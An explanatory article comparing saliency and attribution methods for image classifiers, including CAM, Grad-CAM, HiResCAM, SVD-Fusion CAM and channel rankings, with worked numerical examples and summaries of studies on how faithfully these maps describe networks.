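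Achtibat and colleagues also examined a network that recognises bird species. Its heatmaps almost always highlighted the head or upper body, regardless of species, so they revealed little about why the network chose one species over another. For a northern flicker, the heatmap marked the black eye and the red stripe on the head, but it couldn't show whether the network had used their colour or their shape.

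To test whether this matters to users, Achtibat's team trained two classifiers, one of which relied on a thick black border around the picture. Participants judged from explanations whether the border had affected a prediction. With Grad-CAM, a popular kind of hidden-layer map, they were right 75% of the time when the border mattered and 53% when it didn't. Guessing would give 50%. Participants who saw pixel maps from integrated gradients did about as well as guessing but were the most confident. With explanations that split the map by channel and added example photographs, participants were right 89% of the time when the border mattered and 73% when it didn't. The study can't separate the benefit of splitting the map from that of the photographs. Participants also rated these fuller explanations the least clear.

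### Channels that cancel

Achtibat and colleagues found an example of cancellation among three channels in one layer of VGG-16, another convolutional classifier. On a picture of a remote control, two channels for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control", and a channel for keyboard keys counted against it. On a picture of a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. All three channels respond to the same buttons, so their contributions partly offset each other in a sum over channels, and the buttons look less important than they are. The example covers only a few channels, so it doesn't show how much of a whole map cancels.

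Whether cancellation is a fault depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose one position has attributions of 6 and −5 in its two channels and another has 1 and 0, so both sum to 1. If the rest of the network is linear, removing everything at either position lowers the score by 1, and the map correctly shows them as equal. But removing only the first channel at the first position lowers the score by 6. A reader who wants to know how the decision would change if the network had not detected one feature needs the attribution of each channel.

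Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022), in *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, compared three ways of combining channels. The signed mean is the ordinary sum divided by the number of channels. The mean absolute value ignores the signs, and the variance measures how widely the values spread around their mean. For a position with four channels, the rules give results like these:

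| Attributions | Signed mean | Mean absolute value | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, −1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| −1, −1, −1, 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The signed mean is the only one of the three that shows whether a position counted for or against the class. It is also the only one whose total over all positions is proportional to the total of the attribution table. But it gives the first two rows the same value, although only the first is all zeros.

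The mean absolute value is zero only if every channel's attribution is zero, so positive and negative attributions don't cancel. However, it shows evidence for the class and evidence against it in the same colour. It also tends to produce dense maps, because most positions have at least one channel with some effect.

Variance also avoids cancellation, and Bertolini and colleagues proposed it because it gives sparser maps. Squaring contributes to this because doubling every attribution at a position quadruples the variance, which makes strong positions stand out more. The disadvantage is that a position gets a zero when every channel supports the class equally, as in the last row. Hundreds of channels are unlikely to agree this closely, so the distortion is probably milder in practice.

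Some methods, including Grad-CAM, add up the signed values and then replace negative totals with zero. Replacing them makes a position that counted against the class look like one that had no effect, and it doesn't undo any cancellation in the sum.

Bertolini and colleagues were explaining embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes to represent a picture, so their advice applies only partly to class scores. They suggested using the signed mean when it matters whether a feature helps or hurts a task. They preferred absolute values for finding features that the embedding had failed to capture, which makes sense because a low value then can't result from cancellation.

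In a later test, the choice of rule made almost no difference. Bertolini, Le and colleagues (2023), in *From slides (through tiles) to pixels*, made saliency maps for a network that detects dead tissue in microscope images of rat livers. The network was trained on diagnoses of whole slides, without marks showing where the damage was. They computed activation times gradient at every fifth convolutional layer, combined the channels, stretched the resulting maps to the size of the image and added them up. With each of the three rules, 40% to 50% of the highlighted area fell inside the areas pathologists had marked. The maps tended to follow the border between healthy and dead tissue, which may explain why the overlap was not larger.

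This is weak evidence that the rules are interchangeable. Before comparing the maps, the team replaced each pixel's value with its rank in the image and kept a fixed share of the highest ranks, which removed differences in density between the maps. Summing ten layers may also have hidden differences that a single layer would show. Overlap with the pathologists' marks measures whether a map highlights the damage, not whether it shows what the network used.

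### Stretching the grid over the photograph

Software lays a 14-by-14 map over a 224-by-224-pixel photograph by stretching each cell over a square 16 pixels wide. A position's receptive field is usually much larger than its square, so the evidence can lie outside the bright squares, even though the overlay suggests that it lies inside them. Zhou and colleagues read CAM as the overlay suggests, writing that "simply upsampling" the map identifies the relevant regions. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that the stretching method also affects the picture.

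Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that shows how large this error can be. They trained a variant of VGG-16 with the weights for the bottom 9 rows of the last 14-by-14 grid held at zero, so its final layers use only the top 5 rows. The units in the fifth row also respond to pixels well below their own squares, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the picture, have no effect on the class scores.

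Activation times gradient correctly gives zero at every position in the nine unused rows. But when the map is stretched over the photograph, 61% of the photograph is blank, and 37% looks irrelevant even though pixels there can change the class score. The blank area also depends on the method of stretching, since copying each cell's value over its own square would leave 64% blank. But these figures overstate the practical error because they count every pixel that could have any effect, and pixels near the edge of a receptive field usually have little.

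One remedy is to spread each cell's score over the photograph in a bell shape, which resembles how influence falls off within a receptive field. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (Kim, Koo and colleagues, 2020) proposed Gaussian upsampling so that the stretching would reflect the network's characteristics. But a bell of fixed shape can at best describe a typical case, because in a particular photograph the pixels that drove a cell's activation may all lie to one side of the cell.

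### Tracing a position back to its pixels

In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) work out which pixels of each photograph drove each position. They call the result the position's *instance-specific effective receptive field*.

In convolutional networks, they start at the pixels and work upwards. The activations of all the channels at one position form a list of numbers, or vector. Before the ReLU, this vector is a sum of parts, one from each position in the layer below that feeds into it. The share of a lower position *i* in an upper position *j* is:

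share of i in j = (part from i · vector at j) / (length of the vector at j)²

The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. A part has a larger share the further it extends in the direction of the whole vector. Because the parts add up to the vector, the shares add up to 1. Suppose the vector at *j* is (3, 4), and two lower positions supply (3, 0) and (0, 4). Their dot products with the whole vector are 9 and 16, and dividing these by its squared length, 25, gives shares of 0.36 and 0.64. The pixel map for *j* is then 0.36 times the first position's pixel map plus 0.64 times the second's. Repeating this layer by layer gives a pixel map for every position in the last grid. To explain a class, the researchers weight each of these maps by its position's contribution to the class and add them up.

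In tests on 752 photographs with outlined objects, the method's pixel-scale version scored 0.56 on VGG-16 for how well the map fell on the object, compared with 0.42 for its 7-by-7 version and 0.43 for Grad-CAM. But on a test of faithfulness, the pixel-scale version scored only 0.07, while a 28-by-28 version scored 0.21. Other pixel-scale methods also did poorly on this test, so it may favour smoother maps. Even so, these results are no reason to think that the sharpest map is the most faithful.

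Tracing also doesn't show which detector mattered. It assigns each pair of positions one share that applies to every channel, so an ear channel and a fur channel at the same position get the same pixel map, even if they responded to different pixels.

### Why tracing matters more in vision transformers

A *vision transformer* cuts the picture into square patches and turns each into a vector called a token. In every layer, a step called attention updates each token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens. A transformer can therefore combine distant parts of the picture from the first layer, whereas a convolutional network widens its receptive fields gradually. Many vision transformers also have a class token, which belongs to no patch and gathers information about the whole picture.

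To make a heatmap from a vision transformer, people drop the class token and arrange the remaining tokens in a grid by the image patch each came from. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, point out that this grid is only for display and doesn't imply that the network represents space that way. In deeper layers, a token may contain a lot of information from elsewhere in the picture. They found 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or related methods to vision transformers, and most didn't fully explain how they had adapted the method. This matters because each transformer layer has several sets of numbers that could be mapped, and some mix information from different positions more than others.

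Kim and colleagues looked for the effects of this mixing in CLIP, a transformer trained on pictures with captions. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses each token as a few active features from a long list. They then compared the patch where a feature was strongest with the pixels that drove it, which they traced with a form of relevance propagation. A feature they named "Despair" was strongest on an irrelevant patch of background, but the pixels that drove it showed a heap of spilled pills. Another feature was strongest on seemingly arbitrary patches, but it was driven by three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, so it apparently stood for "three".

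To check the tracing, they added patches to a blank canvas in order of importance and measured how quickly the feature became active again. Patches chosen by tracing generally restored it faster than the patches where it had been most active. Features separated from their evidence were rare in early layers and more common in later ones. Laying a map over the photograph is therefore probably less misleading for an early layer than for a later one, even though a transformer can mix distant patches from its first layer.

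Some background patches carry information about the whole picture. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) studies such patches in DINOv2, a transformer that learns from pictures without labels. In 100 photographs, the researchers picked out background patches that received more attention from the class token than any object patch did. These patches took in an unusual amount of information from the class token around layers 13 to 15, and their vectors became abnormally long only afterwards. When the researchers stopped all patches from reading the class token, the average length of these vectors fell from 523 to 124, while the average for ordinary background patches fell only from 54 to 49. This is good evidence that reading the class token helps make the vectors abnormally long.

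If a classifier uses the token at such a patch, a high score for that position is correct. But someone who sees the score laid over the photograph will wrongly conclude that a blank wall counted as evidence for a dog. Ma and colleagues found that blocking the class token also improved the network's ability to find and outline objects, without any retraining. That could make positions easier to interpret, though the resulting map would explain the altered network instead of the original.

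## What goes wrong when Grad-CAM averages gradients over positions?

Grad-CAM is one of the most widely used methods for mapping a hidden layer. Like the maps described so far, it adds up the channels at each position, but first it replaces each channel's gradients with their average over the grid. This makes no difference in some networks, but in others the map can highlight positions that lowered the class score or had no effect on it.

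### The Grad-CAM formula

CAM requires rebuilding and retraining any network that has several layers between the last grid and the class scores. For VGG-16, this raised the share of pictures on which the network's first guess was wrong from 30.4% to 33.4%. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the retraining by calculating each channel's weight from its gradients:

αₖ = (1/N) × Σₚ ∂S/∂aₖ(p)

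Here N is the number of positions, so αₖ is the average gradient of channel *k*. The map multiplies each channel's activations by its weight and adds up the channels:

Grad-CAM(p) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ × aₖ(p))

For display, software scales the map so that its largest value is 1.

Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and it works for any output that has a gradient, including the probability of a caption. It can also help reveal bias in training data. Selvaraju's team trained a VGG-16 on pictures from an image search to tell doctors from nurses, but it scored only 82% on a new test set. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that it was relying on gender. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The team added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures the same and retrained the network,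 which then scored 90% on a more balanced test set.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested variants of the formula by drawing boxes from the maps and counting how often the class or the box was wrong. Leaving out the ReLU raised the error rate from 59.7% to 75.0%. Using each channel's largest gradient instead of its average made almost no difference (60.0%). Every variant gave each channel a single weight for the whole grid, so the comparison couldn't measure the effect of that restriction.

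### What averaging does to a channel

Suppose a channel has an activation of 4 at each of two positions, with gradients of 3 and −1. The gradients can differ like this if the later layers have separate weights for each position. For example, a wheel near the bottom of a picture might count in favour of "car" and a wheel near the top against it.

| | Bottom | Top |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 4 |
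| Gradient | 3 | −1 |
| Activation times gradient | 12 | −4 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 4 |

The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives 4 at both positions. The map shows equal support for "car" at the top and the bottom, although the wheel at the top lowered the score. If the gradients were 3 and −3, their average would be zero and the channel would disappear from the map, despite contributions of 12 and −12. This cancellation happens within a single channel, before Grad-CAM adds up the channels.

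Because Grad-CAM averages the gradients over positions, they affect how much a channel counts overall but not where it counts. A channel's part of the map therefore always has the same shape as its activations, or that shape with the signs reversed. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) points out this limitation and suggests that the averaging was carried over from CAM, whose networks average the activations.

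Averaging can also change the map's total. With activations of 4 and 1 and gradients of 3 and −1, activation times gradient gives 12 and −1, which total 11. Grad-CAM gives 4 and 1, which total 5. The totals differ because the activation is larger where the gradient is larger, and averaging the gradients separately ignores this. The variant XGrad-CAM corrects the total by weighting each position's gradient by its activation when it averages. The channel's weight becomes 11/5, or 2.2, and the map becomes 8.8 and 2.2, which total 11. But the second position still seems to support the class, even though its activation times gradient is −1.

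### Keeping a gradient for every position

Draelos and Carin proposed HiResCAM, which skips the averaging. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient and sums the products over channels. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had used the same calculation for its maps of positions two years earlier. As with Grad-CAM, software usually replaces negative totals with zero before displaying the map.

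Draelos and Carin also proved that the map is exact for a certain kind of network. Suppose the last grid feeds directly into a single linear layer with a separate weight for every unit. The class score is then

S = Σₚ Σₖ wₖ(p) × aₖ(p) + b

where wₖ(p) is the weight of channel *k* at position *p*, and b is a constant. Each unit's gradient is its weight, so the map is

HiResCAM(p) = Σₖ wₖ(p) × aₖ(p)

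which is exactly the part of the score that comes from position *p*. Adding up the map over all positions gives the class score minus the constant, and setting every activation at one position to zero lowers the score by the map's value there. Grad-CAM replaces wₖ(p) with the average of the channel's weights, a number that plays no part in the network's calculation.

The proof applies only to the last grid, and only if a single linear layer follows it. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method with such a guarantee for every network and layer. The proof also concerns positions in the hidden layer, so it doesn't show which pixels mattered. Channels can still cancel each other at a position.

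The comparison used trained variants of two common networks, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, that end in a single linear layer of this kind. In one picture, Grad-CAM highlighted only the plant for the class "potted plant", while HiResCAM showed that the network had also used other parts of the scene, so averaging made the network look more sensible than it was. Averaging had the opposite effect for a network that detects abnormalities in chest scans. Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the heart or the body wall for a lung abnormality, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often a user would be misled.

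### Networks in which the methods agree

ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet normally end with the averaging and weighted sum that CAM relies on. All the units in a channel then have the same gradient, so averaging the gradients changes nothing, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map. After scaling, this map is also the same as CAM's.

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM still agree if nonlinear layers follow the averaging, because the score depends on each channel only through its average. Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026) compared the two methods on such a network in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*. They turned malicious programs into images and classified them with MobileNetV2, followed by averaging and two more layers. The largest difference between the maps was 0.0000003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is probably rounding error. The averaging would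 make the maps equal on a grid of any size, although Bhavikatti and Stamp attributed the similarity to the grid being only 7 by 7.

So anyone applying Grad-CAM to the final activations of an ordinary ResNet can ignore the problem. It matters in networks such as VGG-16, whose later layers have separate weights for each position, and in the earlier layers of almost any network. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located objects less accurately the earlier the layer, which they attributed to the smaller receptive fields and simpler features there. Averaging is probably also part of the reason. An edge detector may matter only at a dog's ear, but Grad-CAM gives it the same weight across the whole picture.

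In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) describe several attempts to get useful maps from earlier layers. One of the most influential, LayerCAM, keeps a separate gradient for each position but discards the negative ones, which may make its maps depend less on the classifier. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) replaced the weights of a network's final classifying layer with random numbers and compared the maps before and after. The correlation between the two was 0.92 for LayerCAM, 0.33 for Grad-CAM and 0.27 for HiResCAM. A map that hardly changes when the classifier becomes useless can't reveal much about how the network recognises a class. However, the test used the deepest layer, and LayerCAM was designed with earlier layers in mind.

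### A network that can't use part of the picture

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eight methods on their VGG-16 variant, in which the bottom 24% of the picture can't affect the class scores. The network's first guess was right 66.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the same design without this restriction. They think the loss in accuracy was small because the main object is usually near the centre of the picture.

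The test used two sets of 100 pictures, each showing two animals of the same kind, one above the other. Each picture in the first set joins the top of one photograph to the bottom of another. For the second set, an image generator drew one animal stacked on another, and the result was cropped so that one animal was mostly in the region the network doesn't use. An accurate saliency map of the network should be blank in that region.

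A map's strength in the unused region was measured by dividing the sum of its squared values there by the same sum for the whole picture, then taking the square root. A correct map would score 0%, and a uniform one 49%.

| Method | How it weights a channel | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, with more influence for larger activations | 23.8% | 22.8% |
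| Grad-CAM++ | Average of the positive gradients, adjusted with higher derivatives | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Score-CAM | Class score after masking the picture with the channel's activations | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in the class score when the channel is removed | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Opti-CAM | Weights chosen so that the masked picture scores highly | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern in the activations, whatever the class | 51.7% | 55.8% |
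| HiResCAM | Separate gradient at each position | 0% | 0% |

The seven methods that failed all use one weight per channel for the whole grid. If a fur channel raised the class score because of the upper animal, it gets a positive weight, and the map applies that weight to the lower animal's fur too. Ablation-CAM shows that gradients aren't the cause. It removes each channel and measures the effect on the score, so its weight directly measures the whole channel's contribution. But it spreads that contribution over the grid in proportion to the activations, including to positions that the later layers ignore.

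Eigen-CAM did worst because it uses only the activations, without accounting for what the later layers do with them. HiResCAM scored 0% because its gradients are zero in the blocked part of the grid, but it also left 61% of the photograph blank, including some pixels that had an effect.

The error is probably smaller in ordinary photographs, because the test pictures were designed to expose it. Both animals in a test picture belong to the same class, so the same channels respond to both, and the lower one lies in a region the network can't use. The results also varied from picture to picture, with a standard deviation of 13.4 percentage points for Grad-CAM on the joined photographs.

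Taimeskhanov's team also analyzed a simple network that has random weights and can't use the lower half of its input. They proved that if the network has more than 20 channels, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the picture isn't black, including in the unused half. This is weaker evidence than the experiment. With random weights, Grad-CAM's total at each position is as likely to be negative as positive, because reversing the signs of all the weights in the final layer reverses the sign of the total. The expected value is positive only because the ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. The researchers acknowledge that the proof describes a network before training.

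### Between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues developed methods that fall between Grad-CAM, which keeps one number per channel, and HiResCAM, which keeps every gradient. They start with a table of gradients, laid out like the attribution table. Grad-CAM in effect replaces every number in a channel's column with the column's average, which makes all the rows identical. Geometrically, this projects each channel's gradients onto a pattern that is uniform across positions, discarding how the gradients vary from one position to another.

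The resulting table is the product of one channel profile and one position map, and the position map is flat. Any product of a channel profile and a position map is called a *rank-one table*, whether or not the map is flat. A standard technique, singular value decomposition (SVD), finds the rank-one table closest to the original table, as measured by the sum of the squared differences. It can then add a second rank-one table that captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on until nothing is left.

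Suppose a layer has an ear channel and a fur channel, and two positions, a dog's head and its back. The ear channel's gradient is 3 at the head and 0 at the back. The fur channel's gradient is 0 at the head and 1 at the back. Both channels have an activation of 2 at both positions.

| Weights | Ear (head, back) | Fur (head, back) | Squared error | Map (head, back) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 3, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 6, 2 |
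| Closest rank-one table | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 6, 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 5 | 4, 4 |

The closest rank-one table keeps only the stronger of the two patterns, an ear at the head. Grad-CAM keeps both channels but spreads them evenly over the dog.

The squared error limits how wrong the map can be about small changes. If each activation changes by a small amount Δa, the class score changes by roughly the sum of gradient × Δa over all units. If the map uses a weight *w* for each unit instead of the gradient, its total (before the ReLU) changes by the sum of w × Δa. The gap between the two sums is at most

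√(Σ (gradient − w)²) × √(Σ Δa²)

The rank-one table closest to the gradients has the smallest limit of any rank-one table, so Grad-CAM's limit can only be equal or larger. The two are equal only if a pattern that is the same at every position fits the gradients best, as happens when the network averages over positions immediately after the layer.

HiResCAM is the best by this measure because its error is zero. The bound shows how to improve on a flat average, but it doesn't justify discarding any gradients. On real pictures, the closest rank-one table held only 30% to 35% of the total squared size of the gradients, and the first five tables together held 63% to 69%. Shahbodaghkhan's team accepts that dropping the rest makes the map less accurate for small changes, but does so because the maps become more concentrated on the target.

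Keeping the position map also avoids a problem with signs. Reversing the signs of both the position map and the channel profile leaves their product unchanged, so SVD can return either version. A method that keeps only the channel profile may get it with the wrong sign, and the ReLU then removes the region the map should highlight. In the team's tests, this happened on every brain scan. The map's brightest point fell inside the tumour on 0.9% of scans before they corrected the sign and on 22.2% afterwards.

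### Small targets and finer grids

The method also combines maps from two layers with different grids, hence the "fusion" in its name, because a single coarse grid may be unable to locate a small target. A target that covers a fraction ρ of the picture occupies about ρ × N cells in a layer with N positions. Pituitary tumours in the brain scans cover 1.4% of the picture on average. On the deepest layer's 8-by-8 grid, that is 0.9 of a cell, so the brightest point can easily miss the tumour however good the weights are. On a 30-by-30 grid, it is about 12.7 cells.

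Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues recommend adding a finer layer if the target occupies fewer than about four cells of the deepest layer. They reason that a target two cells wide and two high always contains the centre of a cell, where a stretched map has its peak. By that argument, one cell in each direction would be enough, so the threshold is better treated as a rule of thumb. It does fit their measurements on photographs with a 7-by-7 final grid, where adding the finer layer began to reduce the map's overlap with the object once objects occupied somewhere between 3.3 and 4.5 cells.

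The team tested the method on 859 brain scans with tumours and 1,401 photographs of everyday scenes with marked objects, from PASCAL VOC 2012. The tumours cover a few per cent of the scan, while the objects cover 44% of the photograph on average. The networks were EfficientNets, which also average over positions at the end, but the team mapped the values from just before the last nonlinear step, where gradients can still differ between positions.

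In the table below, concentration is the share of the map's strength that falls inside the target, divided by the share of the picture the target covers, so a uniform map scores 1. Overlap is the area shared by the target and the bright part of the map, divided by the total area they cover together.

| Brain scans | Concentration | Peak inside target | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.65 | 19.9% | 11.8% |
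| HiResCAM | 2.02 | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, one layer | 2.19 | 25.8% | 14.9% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 2.31 | 43.3% | 15.4% |

| PASCAL VOC | Concentration | Peak inside target | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.53 | 89.0% | 37.8% |
| HiResCAM | 1.63 | 91.4% | 34.8% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, one layer | 1.72 | 91.2% | 29.0% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 1.71 | 94.7% | 26.1% |

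The large improvement on brain scans came from adding the finer layer. With one layer, SVD-Fusion CAM placed the peak inside the tumour hardly more often than HiResCAM did. For pituitary tumours, adding the finer layer raised the share of peaks inside the tumour from 7.3% to 27.7%. The finer layer helped less with larger objects, as the team had predicted. On the photographs, adding it put the peak inside the object 21 percentage points more often when the object covered less than 5% of the picture, but only 1 point more often when the object covered more than about a third.

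Adding a finer layer doesn't help every method. With a method that reduces each channel's gradients to a single weight, it lowered the share of scans on which the peak fell inside the tumour from 20.5% to 18.7%. Position-specific weights therefore seem necessary for a finer layer to help. It is less clear that the SVD is necessary, because HiResCAM also has position-specific weights. Combining HiResCAM's maps from the same two layers would show how much the SVD adds.

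There is also no good evidence that the more concentrated maps describe the network better. In one test on 180 of the photographs, the researchers hid the picture, restored its pixels in the order given by the map and averaged the class probability along the way. A good map should rank the important pixels first, which raises the probability early and gives a higher average. HiResCAM scored 0.854, the two-layer SVD-Fusion CAM 0.848 and Grad-CAM 0.837. The difference between HiResCAM and SVD-Fusion CAM was small enough that it could be due to chance. On 180 brain scans, SVD-Fusion CAM scored 0.847, slightly ahead of HiResCAM at 0.840 and Grad-CAM at 0.823.

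### Why broad maps help with outlining objects

Grad-CAM had the largest overlap of the methods in the PASCAL VOC table, although its maps were the least concentrated. Draelos and Carin also found that Grad-CAM overlapped more than HiResCAM with the outlined objects in PASCAL VOC. The overlap was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM with their ResNet-34 variant, and 29.4% and 28.9% with their DenseNet-121 variant.

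They also asked 42 people to compare pairs of maps for 250 combinations of picture and class. For all 20 classes, the participants more often described the Grad-CAM map as the smoother or rounder one. They also more often described it as larger for 16 classes and as more focused on the object for 18.

These results don't make Grad-CAM the better explanation, because overlap with the object doesn't measure whether a map describes the network accurately. But researchers also use the maps to train programs that outline objects. Drawing thousands of outlines by hand is slow, so they train these programs on pictures that have only class labels, using a classifier's map as a first guess at where the object is. Eshghi and colleagues describe a line of methods that turn such maps into training data.

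An exact map may be too small if the goal is to cover the whole object. A classifier can often recognise a dog from its face, and HiResCAM then highlights only the face. Grad-CAM gives a fur channel the same weight everywhere, so if the fur on the face supported "dog", the map also highlights the fur on the body. This misrepresents how the network made its decision, but it covers more of the dog.

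Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to train a network to outline objects, but it failed in some cases. In one picture of two people, it outlined only their faces, probably because the map had highlighted nothing else. It also missed bicycles, whose thin frames are hard to capture on a 14-by-14 grid.

Broad maps are also less useful for small objects because they spill over into the background. For PASCAL VOC objects that covered less than a tenth of the picture, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that SVD-Fusion CAM had the largest overlap of all the methods they tested, at 33.3%.

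## What does a ranking of channels show, and what does it hide?

Adding up one channel's attributions over all positions gives its *channel attribution* to the class. These totals are the column sums of the attribution table, and sorting them produces the ranking. With activation times gradient, the formula is:

channel attribution of k = Σₚ aₖ(p) × ∂S/∂aₖ(p)

A ranking can separate cases that look alike on a map, such as the three faces in Achtibat and colleagues' study of an age classifier. The heatmaps for all three faces marked the eyes.

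### The floppy-ear display

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* ranks the channels of GoogLeNet's layer 4d for a photograph of a Labrador retriever and shows the top ones, including floppy-ear detectors, as synthetic pictures. Pointing at a picture brings up the classes its channel supports most and a heatmap over the photograph.

The heatmap restores some of the information about place that the sum removed. However, it shows where the channel was active, which need not be where it contributed to the class. For example, a floppy-ear channel might respond to a dog's ear and, more strongly, to a fold in the blanket behind it:

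| | Ear | Fold in blanket |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 6 |
| Gradient for "Labrador retriever" | 1.5 | 0 |
| Contribution | 6 | 0 |

The heatmap is brightest at the fold. A reader would correctly conclude that the fold activated the channel as an ear would, but might also wrongly conclude that this raised the Labrador score. The channel's whole contribution to that score came from the real ear.

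Multiplying each activation by its gradient before drawing the heatmap would fix this. It would need no extra passes through the network, because the display already uses these gradients to rank the channels. But the noise from max-pooling would need correcting, as it does in maps over positions.

The difference between the two heatmaps is probably large in practice. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026), Melander, Alaoui and colleagues examined individual channels of ResNet-50, a common convolutional classifier. With every attribution method they used, a channel's contributions were consistently concentrated in fewer positions than its activations. A channel may respond to a texture in two places even though the texture helps to identify the object in only one of them.

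### Channels that help in one place and hurt in another

Adding up a channel's attributions can also hide large effects, because positive and negative attributions cancel. If a zebra stands next to a striped fence, for example, the stripes on the zebra count toward "zebra", while those on the fence count against it because the later layers treat them as part of a fence.

| Channel | Zebra | Fence | Total |
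|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 7 | −6 | 1 |
| Hooves | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The ranking puts hooves above stripes. But if the later layers are linear, removing the stripe channel's activations only where the zebra is would lower the score by 7, so the zebra's stripes do matter to the score despite the channel's lower rank.

Giving each channel two totals, one for its positive attributions and one for its negative ones, avoids this cancellation. The stripe channel would then have totals of 7 and −6, which would show that it had attributions of both signs, but not at which positions. Layer 4d would have 1,056 totals instead of 528, still a small fraction of the number of entries in its attribution table.

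### Contributions across 50,000 photographs

Melander's team wanted to know how channels act together, so it needed rankings for many photographs. Its method, CODEC (short for contribution decomposition), computes channel attributions for a large set of photographs and then searches these attributions for recurring groups of channels.

The team used the 50,000 photographs in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. For each photograph, they used integrated gradients to compute every unit's contribution to the highest class score, then added up the contributions across all positions in each channel. This produced one table per layer, with a row for each channel and a column for each photograph. Using all 1,000 class scores would have added a third axis and made the tables 1,000 times larger.

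The calculation took 4.1 hours for 16 layers on one graphics processor, compared with 1.3 hours for a version of activation times gradient. To save time, the team used only 10 steps between the baseline and the picture, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues usually found necessary, so these channel totals may be somewhat inaccurate.

To measure how far a few channels dominated each decision, the team used the Hoyer sparsity index. For a layer with *n* channels and contributions *c*, the usual formula is:

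sparsity = (√n − Σ|c| / √Σc²) / (√n − 1)

The index is 0 if all channels have contributions of the same size and 1 if only one channel contributes. With four channels, contributions of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give an index of 0, contributions of 3, 1, 0 and 0 give 0.74, and contributions of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give 1.

Contributions were sparser than activations at every layer the team measured, and they became sparser with depth. Many channels respond to a photograph, but far fewer have a large total effect on the answer. This makes it more reasonable to read only the top of a ranking, especially in a later layer. But a channel can have a small total because large positive and negative contributions cancelled, so a low rank doesn't prove that the channel was irrelevant.

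The rankings also varied more between classes than the activations did. Melander and colleagues averaged the channel totals over the photographs of each class, counted the independent patterns needed to account for 95% of the variation, and found more for contributions than for activations. A ranking by contribution is therefore probably more informative about a particular class than a list of the most active channels.

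### Cancellation at different depths

To study cancellation, the team summed each channel's positive and negative contributions separately. In early layers, the sizes of the two totals were highly correlated, so channels that raised the score strongly at some positions also tended to lower it strongly at others. The correlation weakened with depth, as each channel increasingly either raised the score or lowered it.

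Melander's team suggests that early channels need both positive and negative contributions because the edges and textures they detect are similar at neighbouring positions. Contributions of opposite sign could remove this repetition, much as some cells in the retina respond to the difference between a spot and its surroundings. The team didn't test this explanation.

Part of the trend follows from the network's design. As in GoogLeNet, a channel in the last grid can't raise a class's score at one position and lower it at another, at least with a baseline of zero. So the channels had to become one-sided by the last grid, but the design doesn't determine how early this happens.

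A high correlation also doesn't mean that most of the contributions cancel. If every channel's negative total were a tenth the size of its positive total, the correlation would be perfect but the ranking would lose little. To measure the loss directly, one could divide the size of each channel's net total by the sum of the absolute values of its contributions. The stripe channel would score 1/13 and the hoof channel 1.

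Even so, the results are a good reason to trust a ranking more in a late layer than in an early one. Cancellation probably doesn't explain why contributions become sparser with depth, because positive and negative effects are most evenly balanced in the early layers, where contributions are least sparse. It could still explain part of the gap between contributions and activations.

### Finding channels that act together

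A ranking lists channels separately, although the network may need several of them together to recognise an object. CODEC finds such groups with a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild each photograph's channel totals from a few entries in a long list. Each entry is a *mode*, a fixed profile of channels. In the formula

c ≈ D × z

Here *c* is the list of channel totals for one photograph, *D* contains the modes, and *z* contains the strength of each mode in that photograph. If a mode consists of 1 unit of an ear channel and 0.5 units of a fur channel, a strength of 4 accounts for contributions of 4 from the ear channel and 2 from the fur channel.

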